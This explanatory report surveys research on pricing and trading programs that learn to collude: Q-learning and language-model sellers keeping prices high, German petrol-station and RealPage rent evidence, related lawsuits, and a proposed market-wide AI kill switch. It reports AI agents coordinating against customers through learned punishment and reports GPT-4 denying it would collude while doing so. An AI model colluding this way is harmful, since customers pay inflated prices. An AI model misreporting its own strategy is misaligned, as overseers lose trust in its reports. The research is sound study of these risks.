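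That work includes Project Logos, the simulated market in which language models manage portfolios. BIS says one of its aims is to explore interventions that would change the agents' behaviour. The simulations could also help show whether the market-wide kill switch that Breeden raised is necessary. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, also called for an AI kill switch in September 2026 (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). Business Quarter reported that in November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee asked for safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority.

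A market-wide switch would be harder to design than one for a single firm. Agents that all sell at once may each be working properly, so there may be no faulty model to detect. The switch would then have to respond to prices or trading volumes, as existing halts do, and could cause the same rush to sell before it took effect. A switch that stopped only AI agents would also remove any liquidity they were supplying, much as simultaneous safety pauses removed liquidity from the share market in 2010.

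## Laboratory experiments in which pricing programs learn to collude

Two sellers who keep their prices steadily too high would not trigger any of the limits on trading algorithms. Competition law may not stop them either, because it typically targets explicit agreements, which tacit collusion does not involve. Economists have used simulated markets to test whether pricing programs can learn tacit collusion by themselves.

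### Why competitors might keep prices high

Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them $6, to 100 customers a week. Each shop can charge $8 or $9. Customers go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are the same. One shop's weekly profit is then:

| | Rival charges $9 | Rival charges $8 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop charges $9 | $150 | $0 |
| Shop charges $8 | $200 | $100 |

A shop earns more that week by charging $8, whatever its rival does. If the shops competed only once, both would charge $8 and earn $100 each, even though each would have earned $150 if both had charged the higher price. Economists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium because neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

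Shops that compete every week have another option. Suppose each charges $9 as long as both did so the week before, and otherwise charges $8 forever. A shop that undercuts now gains $50 once and loses $50 in every later week. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the discount factor, δ, which is how much a dollar of profit next week is worth today. The later losses are worth

$50 × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

so undercutting pays only if δ is below 0.5. If δ is 0.95, a shop that undercuts gives up $950 to gain $50.

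The shops can reach this arrangement without speaking to each other, but the same theory also allows both to charge $8 every week. As Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, the theory shows which prices sellers could sustain but does not predict which they will reach. Researchers therefore have to run pricing programs to find out what the programs will do.

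### Two programs and a table of prices

The best-known experiment is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. In its main version, two programs sell similar products and set their prices at the same time in each period. The quantity that seller i sells is

qᵢ = e^((a − pᵢ)/μ) ÷ (e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and a is the quality of the products, set at 2 for both. μ, set at 0.25, measures how different the products seem to customers. Customers switch more readily to the cheaper product when μ is smaller. The 1 at the end represents the option of buying nothing. Each unit costs 1 to supply.

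With these numbers, the competitive price (the Nash equilibrium if the sellers meet only once) is about 1.47, and each seller earns 0.223 per period. A monopolist who owned both products would charge 1.92 and earn 0.338 on each. Each seller has a strong incentive to undercut the monopoly price, because dropping to 1.65 while its rival stayed at 1.92 would raise its own profit by about a fifth and cut the rival's by about two-fifths.

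The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. They started with no knowledge of the market, and their only aim was profit. Each could choose from 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price, and could remember only the two prices from the previous period. That gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible states. For each state and each price it could set, a program kept an estimate, Q, of the total discounted profit that would follow, which made a table of 3,375 numbers. After every period it updated one of them:

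new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × highest Q(s′, a′)]

In this rule, s is the program's previous state, a is the price it chose (not the quality a in the demand formula), and π is the profit it earned. The new state, s′, is the pair of prices the two sellers have just charged, and "highest Q(s′, a′)" is the highest estimate in the table for any price a′ the program could set next. The discount factor, δ, was 0.95. The learning rate, α, sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and was 0.15 in the experiment that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely. Suppose the old estimate is 6.00, the program earns 0.34, and the highest estimate in the new state is 6.40. The new estimate is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.34 + 0.95 × 6.40), or about 6.06.

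A program that always chose the price with the highest estimate would gather no data on other prices, so it also has to explore. In period t, each program picked a price at random with probability e^(−βt), where β was 0.000004. This probability fell from 100% at the start to 67% after 100,000 periods and less than 2% after a million.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each choice of settings. They counted a session as settled once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions settled, taking from about 400,000 to several million periods.

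### How much the programs earned

To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues defined an index called the average profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit measure is 0 if the sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, it ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. It averaged 0.85 in the experiment with the settings above, so each seller earned about 44% more than under competition. Only 28% of those sessions ended with both programs charging the same constant price. In the others, the two prices differed or moved in short cycles.

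Changes to the market usually lowered the profit gain but did not eliminate it:

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two equal sellers | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| Two sellers, one with a quarter of the other's costs | 0.71 |
| Two sellers, large random changes in demand | 0.70 |
| Two sellers with identical products | above 0.77 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |

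The results with three and four sellers are striking because people find it hard to collude in groups of that size. In early laboratory experiments, human players often colluded tacitly in pairs, but rarely in threes and almost never in fours, although some later experiments found more collusion in larger groups. *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, in which sellers take turns setting prices, also found that Q-learning programs can learn to collude when they have few prices to choose from. With more prices available, the programs increasingly moved through price cycles that stayed above the competitive level.

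### What happens after a price cut

High prices alone do not prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited for each pair to settle, then forced one program to cut its price for a single period to the level that would earn it the most if its rival did not react. Both programs then returned to their learned strategies.

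The rival retaliated in the next period. In sessions where both programs had been charging 1.78, it cut its price to about 1.54, not far above the competitive price. The program that had made the forced cut also kept its price low. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced total discounted profit for the program that made it by 3–4% on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

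The programs' reaction to small forced cuts is especially good evidence of punishment, because both went below the price of the cut before coming back up. A market just drifting back to its resting point would not usually fall further first. The programs never learned the permanent price war of the two-shop example. Calvano and colleagues think this is because a program that was still exploring would sooner or later have set one off by accident.

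Two control experiments support the same conclusion. Programs with no memory, which cannot punish rivals, had a profit gain only slightly above what the coarse list of prices could produce by itself. Programs that gave little weight to future profits also competed more. When δ was 0.35, the profit gain fell to 0.16, although it rose slightly at even lower values of δ.

### Slow learners and identical rivals

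At the middle of the range of settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which would be more than 2,300 years for a shop that changed its price once a day. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined how the algorithm works and saw "no immediate reason for alarm". The journal version says that Q-learning can learn to collude only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's own objective. With a discount factor of 0.95, a profit 100 periods away is worth less than 1% of the same profit today, so a firm that really had this objective would not care what its program did after several hundred thousand periods.

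Calvano and colleagues had recognised the problem and replied that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation first. To test the second idea, they gave programs that had already settled new rivals. The profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, because each program had learned to coordinate with one particular rival. It then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original time. Periods are also much shorter in financial markets, where programs could interact millions of times within days.

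Newer algorithms learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used the same kind of market with a more modern type of reinforcement learning that can set any price instead of choosing from a list. These programs could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about six months if prices changed every five minutes. In 36% of the simulations, the programs had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the rest, a cut was typically profitable, but only by a few hundredths of a percent. Faster learning weakens the objection about speed but does not remove it, since many shops change prices much less often than every five minutes.

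The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* also objects that the competitors are committed to using the same algorithm. Real firms buy or build different software, and Calvano and colleagues agreed that coordination might be easier between programs of the same type. However, *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) argues that unequal pricing technology can increase collusion.

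### Learned threats or poor exploration?

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied simple programs that buy and sell a good they can store, such as electricity in batteries. The programs quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin showed that imperfect exploration could explain this even if the programs had no sophisticated strategy.

In the two-shop example, this can happen if both shops use the same program and happen to test prices in step, charging $9 one week and $8 the next. Each program records a profit of $150 at $9 and $100 at $8, so it ranks $9 higher. Neither ever records the $200 that a shop would earn by undercutting the other. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) attributes this explanation to a 2021 study by Hansen, Misra and Pai, which looked at pairs of identical programs.

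If poor exploration causes the apparent collusion, better programs may prevent it. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov found in simulations that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the ones that only seem to collude. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of this research, describes a study in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude at all.

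Poor exploration does not explain the results of Calvano and colleagues as easily. It would not make programs punish a price cut, and it should also have kept prices high in the control experiment, where the programs had no memory. Calvano and colleagues also calculated the best reply to each program's final strategy. In about half of the sessions, both programs were playing the best reply to each other, and on average programs gave up only 0.2% of their profit compared with playing the best reply.

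The cause of the high price also determines which kind of unintended harm it is under Lindner and colleagues' test. If the cause was poor exploration, a perfect optimiser would discover that undercutting is profitable, and the harm would count as malfunction. If the rival would retaliate against undercutting, a perfect optimiser would keep its price high, so the harm would come from the goal as specified, though only because the rival has a similar strategy. The experiment by Calvano and colleagues seems to be mostly of the second kind. Customers pay the same high price in both cases.

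### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that prices could stay high even if regulators banned pricing programs that retaliate. Such a ban might seem like a simple rule because economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that depend on reward and punishment.

Suppose a product costs nothing to supply and customers will pay up to $10 for it. The first seller uses a "no-regret" program, which learns to earn, over time, about as much as the best fixed price would have earned. The second seller ignores its rival and each week charges either $4 or $10, chosen by a coin toss. If the program charges just under $4, it wins every customer and earns about $4 per customer. If it charges just under $10, it wins only in the weeks when the second seller charges $10, but it earns about $5 on average, so it learns to charge just under $10. The second seller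 makes $4 in the weeks when it is cheaper, or $2 on average. Customers pay about $7 on average, whereas full competition would have pushed the price almost to zero.

The second seller's prices do not depend on what its rival does, so it cannot be threatening anyone. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that prices end up well above the competitive level with any no-regret program, as long as the second seller does at least as well as it would by setting prices at random. Their calculations suggest that prices can reach at least 74% of the monopoly level. They also found pairs of strategies of this type in which neither seller could gain by switching algorithms, so the high prices do not depend on either seller making a mistake.

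The result depends on the second seller sticking to its random prices while the first one learns. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found that, in the simpler of their two market models, prices fall to the competitive level if both sellers use certain common kinds of no-regret program. Bichler and colleagues got a similar result in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. They ran seven standard learning programs in all 28 possible pairings, and after ten million periods, 25 pairings were at or near the competitive price.

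High prices are therefore far from inevitable when pricing programs learn. The 2025 review also reports little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices, so the experiments are a poor guide to how often collusion happens in practice.

### Language models as sellers

Language models have already learned much about business from human writing, so they do not need hundreds of thousands of periods of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of models into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used, for only 300 periods. Their first experiments, in late 2023 and early 2024, used OpenAI's GPT-4. In each period, each model received its instructions, its costs, up to 100 periods of price and sales history, and notes it had written to itself. The researchers did not tell it the demand formula or that its rival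 was a program. The two models could communicate only through their prices.

Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both made long-run profit the top priority, and neither mentioned collusion. The first added that the model should not do anything to "undermine profitability". The second added that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. With the second version, prices averaged 1.69 and the profit gain was about 0.55. With the first, prices were even higher, sometimes above the monopoly level, and total profits were close to a monopolist's. GPT-4 answered correctly with either version when asked whether undercutting sells more, so the extra sentence in the second version gave it no new information.

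GPT-4 may have kept prices high to avoid price wars. Of the 239 sentences in its plans that mentioned a price war, 221 were about avoiding one. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. The method also erased the rest of the notes, which may itself have affected prices.

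There is less evidence that GPT-4 punished price cuts. With the first set of instructions, when one seller's price was 0.10 lower, the other's was only about 0.01 lower in the next period. With the second set, the reaction was weaker still. These figures come from ordinary price movements, not a forced cut, so they can't be compared directly with the much sharper reactions of the Q-learning programs. But a model that predicts a price war may keep its price high even if its rival would hardly react.

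A seller could not have discovered this behavior by asking the model, because GPT-4's answer was no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found a different kind of cooperation, in which models that chose how much of several products to sell divided the markets among themselves.

### Results from 2026

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first set of instructions. Prices averaged 1.79 over the last 50 periods, still well above the competitive level. The profit gain averaged about 0.43 and was about 0.60 in the median run. GPT-5.2 earned less than GPT-4 had with the same instructions.

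In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1 to test what happens when sellers differ. They made a model "patient" or "short-sighted" by changing the period over which they instructed it to maximise profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| Two short-sighted models | about 0% |
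| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
| Two models, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| A patient model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Most of these results fit the theory. A short-sighted seller gives little weight to future retaliation, and a seller that cannot see its rival's past prices cannot tell when to retaliate. The pair of different-sized models is an exception to the idea that variety protects customers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Three sellers also reached higher prices than two, although they took longer. Keppo and colleagues found the same broad pattern with GPT-5-mini, and found that explicit instructions to avoid collusion affected the models' behaviour.

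Instructions about time do not always work, however. Fish and colleagues had also told GPT-4 that earlier profit is better than later profit, which should make collusion harder, but its prices hardly changed. This instruction was much weaker than telling a model to consider only the near future.

In October 2026, Bichler and colleagues showed that much also depends on the information the model receives. In one version of their experiment, the model received the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every period. Two such models kept prices high even in the market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. In another version, the model received only a summary of its own results and, every 25 periods, set how often to use each price. Two of these models soon moved close to the competitive price.

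Bichler and colleagues then changed these features one at a time, in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. Changing how the model expressed its price made little difference. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the full history with a summary, lowered prices the most. They ran each version only five times and the results varied widely, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

A language model that sees its rival's prices can also push prices up when the rival is not a language model. In one run, the rival followed a simple rule: it raised its price after any period with sales and lowered it after any period without. The language model began to match the rival's price exactly. Customers split evenly when prices are equal, so the rival always made sales and kept raising its price. By period 21, both sellers had reached the highest price allowed.

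Firms could have good reason to adopt language models even if they don't want to collude. Over 2,000 periods against four standard learning programs, the version given only summaries earned 71–72% of the two sellers' combined profit, mostly by undercutting rivals that were still exploring. Such undercutting is ordinary competition and benefits customers. If the rivals then adopt language models too, prices could end up high or low, depending partly on whether each firm gives its model the others' prices. A firm could make high prices less likely by withholding that information from its own model, but it would have little reason to, because high prices would raise its profit too.

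## Field evidence from petrol stations and rented housing

Economists cannot force a pricing program in a real market to cut its price and watch how its rival reacts. Often they cannot tell which sellers use such programs, so field studies are rare. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026), a study of bidding software in electricity markets, mentions only two earlier ones on how adopting algorithms changes the way firms compete. One covers petrol stations in Germany, and the other covers rented apartments in the United States, where many landlords bought their software from the same company.

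### Petrol stations in Germany

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change immediately to a government unit, which shares the prices with apps that help drivers find cheap petrol. Stations can also use the data to watch each other's prices. Pricing software for stations became widely available in 2017. Its developers said it learned from past prices and sales, kept learning while in use, and mostly ran without human intervention.

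Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how the software affected stations' margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred which ones did from the prices. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in a shorter article with the same title.

For each station, the researchers tracked how many times a day it changed its price, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how strongly its prices responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They then found the week with the sharpest break in each of these four measures. A station might, for example, change its price five times a day until June 2017 and nine times a day afterwards. Because a single break could have many causes, they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two measures had breaks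 within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this standard, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopted the software may differ from other stations in ways that also affect margins. An ambitious new manager, for instance, might buy the software and also raise margins in other ways. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, which is something that makes adoption more likely but should not affect margins in any other way. They chose the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's headquarters can subsidise new technology for its stations, and its decision to do so should not depend on who manages one of them. In effect, the method compares stations whose brands adopted the software widely with stations whose brands did not. This comparison would be misleading if the adopting brands also changed something else about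 their pricing at the same time.

Adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but the effect depended on local competition. A working paper by Assad and colleagues from January 2021 used three measures instead of four and counted more stations as adopters, but found the same pattern:

| | 2021 working paper | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of stations counted as adopters | about 30% | about 20% |
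| Average change in an adopter's margin | +9% | about +15% |
| Adopter with no local competitor | no significant change | no increase |
| Small market, only some stations adopted | no change | no increase |
| Small market, every station adopted | +38% | almost +40% |

The small markets in the working paper had two stations, while those in the 2024 version had two or three. An earlier version by Assad and colleagues, from 2020, put the increase at 28% where both stations adopted. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on the dangers of interacting AI systems, still cites that figure, but the later estimates supersede it.

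In the 2021 version, prices rose by about 4 cents a litre where both stations adopted the software, so a driver buying 50 litres paid about €2 more. Stations without competitors did not gain, and their highest prices fell a little. They should have gained too if the software had simply become better at predicting demand. The software did not raise margins against a human competitor either. Drivers seem to have been harmed only where every station in a market had the software.

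### Did the programs learn not to compete?

According to the 2021 version, margins started to rise about a year after both stations had adopted the software. A program that was simply better at setting prices should have raised margins sooner, whereas programs that learn by trial and error may need a long time to discover that undercutting is unprofitable. The delay fits the laboratory results of Calvano and colleagues, but only loosely. Even a station that changes its price ten times a day makes only 3,650 changes in a year, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of periods those simple programs needed. The commercial software must have learned more efficiently, perhaps because it started with historical data. Alternatively, station owners or software suppliers may have gradually adjusted the settings. The data end in December 2018, so they cover only about six months of higher margins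 for a station that adopted in mid-2017.

Where both stations had adopted algorithmic pricing, each also became more likely to cut its price immediately after its rival did, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The more expensive station became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. A station gains little from a price cut if its rival matches it at once, so this could work like the learned punishment in the laboratory. It is weaker evidence, though, because ordinary competitors match price cuts too.

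The researchers never saw the programs' code. They inferred which stations had adopted the software from pricing behaviour, which local competition can also change. The end of a price war, for example, could alter how often stations change their prices and also raise their margins, with no new software involved. Using adoption by a station's brand as an instrument reduces this problem, since a local price war should not affect a whole brand.

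They also could not tell whether competing stations used the same program. Harrington (2024), an economist who studies pricing software from outside suppliers, notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. Some competing pairs may therefore have shared a supplier, which could have coordinated their prices without either program learning to collude. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand, and they recommend a census of the software that stations use.

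### RealPage and rents in the United States

Researchers do know who supplied the pricing software for rented apartments. RealPage, a Texas company, sells programs that give landlords daily rent recommendations. These programs drew on confidential data from competing landlords. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) reports that RealPage bought its main competitor's program, LRO, in 2017 and from then on supplied more than 95% of the landlords who used such software.

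Calder-Wang and Kim collected records of which management companies used the software from 2005 to 2019 and matched them with rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas. The software could raise rents in two ways. It might help each landlord react faster to demand, or it might recommend the rents that would earn its users the most as a group. In a boom, both would lead to higher rents. In a recession, a landlord who reacts faster should cut rents sooner, and users of the software did so from 2008 to 2010. They also filled more of their apartments than other landlords. During the recovery from 2014 to 2016, they charged more than other landlords and had more empty apartments.

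Where more of the nearby buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. This suggests coordination, because faster reactions alone should move rents and occupancy in the same direction, although higher local costs could produce the same pattern. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore estimated how renters in ten cities choose between buildings. They compared two models of rents, one in which each landlord maximised only its own profit and one in which all users of the same program maximised their combined profit. Before the 2017 merger, the combined-profit model fit better for both programs, but they found no significant sign of coordination between users of different programs.

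The gap between the two models averaged $25 a month per apartment in 2019. About 4.2 million apartments used the software. Calder-Wang and Kim put the total gap at about $1.5 billion a year, although multiplying their rounded figures gives about $1.3 billion.

The Council of Economic Advisers (2024), the White House's economists, arrived at a higher figure. They estimated that coordination cost renters in buildings with the software an average of $70 a month, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023, as NLIHC, a housing charity, reported. This is not an independent check, because the Council's appendix takes its estimates of renters' behaviour from a 2024 version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper. In those estimates, a building that raises its rent by 1% on its own loses 4.79% of its demand, mostly to other buildings. If every building raises its rent by 1%, demand falls by only 1.93%, because renters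 have fewer places to go. For areas where only some landlords used the software, the Council took a value in between:

demand lost per 1% rise in rent = 4.79 − 2.86 × share of apartments using the software

The rent increase depends on that share. In a simplified example using a textbook rule, a seller that loses e% of demand for each 1% price rise earns the most by charging cost × e ÷ (e − 1). If a quarter of apartments use the software, e falls from 4.79 to about 4.08 and the most profitable rent rises by about 5%, or $73 on a rent of $1,500. If a tenth do, it rises by less than 2%. The Council appears to have counted users of both RealPage programs together, which would help explain its higher figure. The $25 estimate seems better supported, because Calder-Wang and Kim tested for coordination and found it only among users of the same program.

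Luke Froeb, Steven Tschantz and Daniel Sokol suggest in a PYMNTS article why the effect might be small. When most apartments are full, a building has little room for tenants who leave a more expensive neighbouring building. The more expensive building therefore faces less competition even without coordination, so coordinating adds little.

Sharing data might also have changed rents without any collusion, because landlords who know more about the market may charge different rents even if each acts only in its own interest (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*). If RealPage's software did aim for its users' combined profit, then under Lindner and colleagues' test the harm came from the goal as specified. But Calder-Wang and Kim did not have access to the algorithm and do not claim to explain how the coordination arose.

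### The lawsuits

*Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022. On 15 October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements between the renters and dozens of landlords. According to Angeion Group, which runs the official settlement website, the landlords will pay $359,925,000 but deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who was right. RealPage is not on the site's list of settling defendants.

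The settlements cover leases from October 2018 to November 2025. If the software had added $25 a month to the rent of 4.2 million apartments throughout that time, the fund would repay about 4% of the extra rent. This comparison is rough because the landlords who settled ran only some of those apartments.

The US Department of Justice sued RealPage separately in August 2024 and announced a settlement in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that RealPage did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing. A judge approved the deal in May 2026, according to Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026).

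The settlement treats using data to recommend rents differently from using it to train models, as the Department of Justice (2025) explained to the court. The software can no longer use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent. RealPage can still train its models on such data, but only once they are at least 12 months old, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. The models cannot estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state, and RealPage has to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices.

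Some landlords settled with governments too. LivCor, a subsidiary of the investment company Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. Greystar, another large landlord, can still set rents with software, but not software that uses competitors' confidential data, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

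### Why the law treats the two cases differently

Competition law focuses on agreements rather than high prices because, as Clark and Ershov explain, collusion is hard to prove from prices alone. Regulators therefore look for communication between competitors. If two petrol stations each buy a pricing program and the programs learn not to undercut each other, nobody has agreed to anything. In most countries, a station could therefore legally use such a program, even if drivers paid as much as they would to a cartel.

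Each landlord had a contract with RealPage and gave it confidential data, so renters could point to something closer to an agreement. Lawyers call this arrangement "hub-and-spoke" collusion, with the software company as the hub and its customers as the spokes. Still, a contract with a supplier is not necessarily an agreement with its other customers. McQuade (2025) argues in the *Iowa Law Review* that current antitrust law does not adequately cover RealPage's arrangement and that new legislation is necessary.

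Several states have banned landlords from using algorithms to set rents. New York's ban, the first by a state, took effect on 15 December 2025, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2025). Squire Patton Boggs describes the law as treating shared rent-setting software as collusion, even without a separate agreement. RealPage sued to overturn it, Bloomberg Government reported in *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law* (2025). Connecticut's ban on using "revenue management" software to set rents took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Legislators in 23 states introduced bills on rent-setting software in 2025, including a similar ban in Colorado that the governor vetoed, according to Clark (2025), in *State Lawmakers’ Concern with AI-Based Home Rental Pricing*.

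A California law that took effect the same day as Connecticut's applies to every industry. It covers pricing tools that use competitors' data, and it prohibits using or distributing them as part of an agreement to restrain trade, as well as forcing another firm to adopt one. None of these laws would clearly apply to the German stations if their programs learned separately, because New York's and Connecticut's cover only housing and California's requires an agreement or coercion.

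In September 2026, California also gave state and local prosecutors the power to sue a single business for anticompetitive conduct, according to CalMatters' *Newsom signs anti-monopoly bill after bruising legislative battle* (2026). This could let prosecutors bring some cases without proving an agreement between firms. They would still have to show that the firm's own conduct was anticompetitive, which could be difficult if its program only charged high prices and matched a rival's cuts.

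Some economists would regulate the pricing rules. Clark and Ershov note that people's reasons for keeping prices high are hidden, whereas a program's rules are in its code, so regulators could ban rules that make collusion more likely. This works best for rules that people write. The code of a learning program may show only how it learns, so regulators would have to examine the strategy it learns. Clark and Ershov also suggest testing programs in simulated markets before firms use them, and flagging any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. This is close to what Calvano and colleagues did in the laboratory. But such a test would miss strategies that don't involve retaliation, like the random pricing that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues studied.

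## Trading programs that learn to trade less aggressively

Traders with private information can stop competing with each other by trading less, much as petrol stations can by charging more. Buying an underpriced asset pushes up its price, which reduces the profit on every unit. Traders who all know the asset is underpriced therefore earn more in total if they all buy less.

### Two traders with the same information

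Suppose two traders know that an asset is worth $12 more than its current price. Each unit they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price for everything they buy. If one trader buys x units and the other buys y, the first earns

profit = x × (12 − x − y)

If the traders compete, each buys 4 units, because neither can then gain by changing only its own order. If they collude, each buys 3, although either could earn more by buying 4.5 while the other still buys 3.

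| | Units bought | Price rise | Traders' profits | Sellers' total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 and 4 | $8 | $16 and $16 | $32 |
| Both collude | 3 and 3 | $6 | $18 and $18 | $36 |
| One breaks ranks | 4.5 and 3 | $7.50 | $20.25 and $13.50 | $33.75 |

The people who sell to the traders lose $4 more under collusion, even though they sell fewer units. That $4 is a transfer to the traders. Collusion also leaves the price $6 too low instead of $4 too low, which can mislead anyone who uses the price to decide where to invest or how much to lend. This price-mediated harm need not produce a matching gain for anyone else.

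As with the two shops that met every week, the threat of retaliation can sustain collusion. A trader who cheats gains $2.25 once. If both traders then compete for one period, each loses $2, or $1.90 after applying a discount factor of 0.95. That is too little to deter cheating, but two periods of competition, with a total discounted loss of about $3.70, are enough. However, unlike a shop, which can see its rival's price, a trader usually can't see who placed which order.

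### A simulated market with informed traders

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether programs could learn to hold back anyway. They extended Kyle's classic model, the source of the straight-line rule for price impact. In each period, the participants trade a new asset whose value varies at random around a known average. The simulation reveals the value at the end of the period. There are four kinds of participant:

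- Informed speculators, two of them in the main version, know the asset's value in advance.
- Noise traders buy or sell random amounts for reasons that have nothing to do with the value.
- "Information-insensitive" investors buy when the price is below the long-run average and sell when it is above, whatever the reason.
- A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders but cannot tell them apart. It sets a price that balances two aims: keeping its own holdings small and keeping the price close to the asset's value.

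The information-insensitive investors follow the rule

units bought = −ξ × (price − average value)

where ξ measures how strongly they respond to the price. When ξ is 500, they take the other side of most of the speculators' trades, and each extra unit bought raises the price by about 0.002. If the asset is worth 1 more than average, two competing speculators would then buy about 167 units each, and two colluding ones about 125. The ratio is 4 to 3, as in the simple example. When ξ is only 5, the market maker relies much more on working out the asset's value from the orders, as in Kyle's original model.

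The speculators used Q-learning, the method in the pricing experiments by Calvano and colleagues. Each knew the current asset's value and remembered the previous period's price and value. With 15 possible order sizes, each speculator needed a table of 46,500 estimates. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, continuing each session until no speculator's strategy had changed for a million periods. Depending on the settings, this took from about 20 million to 50 billion periods.

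### Punishment triggered by prices

When ξ was 500 and there was little noise, the speculators learned to punish each other without seeing each other's orders. After the simulation reveals an asset's value, each speculator can compare it with the price. If the price moved further than usual for an asset of that value, a speculator probably traded too much. Both speculators then trade aggressively in the next period, which lowers both their profits.

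Dou and colleagues demonstrated this by forcing one speculator to place a larger order for a single period. That speculator earned more and its rival earned less. In the next period, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual, then gradually returned to smaller orders.

The speculators also punished each other for price moves that none of them had caused. When Dou and colleagues added an unexpected noise trade equal to 0.25% of a speculator's typical order, the speculators on average did not react. Trades of about 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off a similar burst of aggressive trading. This suggests that the speculators react once a price move passes a threshold, as economists had already described in theories of collusion between firms that can't observe each other directly. When Dou and colleagues removed the previous price from the speculators' memory, the extra profit disappeared.

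Dou and colleagues explain how Q-learning programs can learn to trade less aggressively even though they do not model their rivals. At first the programs trade at random, and large orders do better on average. As the programs explore less, they settle into competition, and their estimates of the profit available after a large price move become low. An aggressive trade after a small price move leads to that less profitable situation, so its estimated value gradually falls below that of a smaller order. Both programs then switch to smaller orders and earn more. They still trade aggressively after large price moves, which now works as a punishment for departing from the smaller orders.

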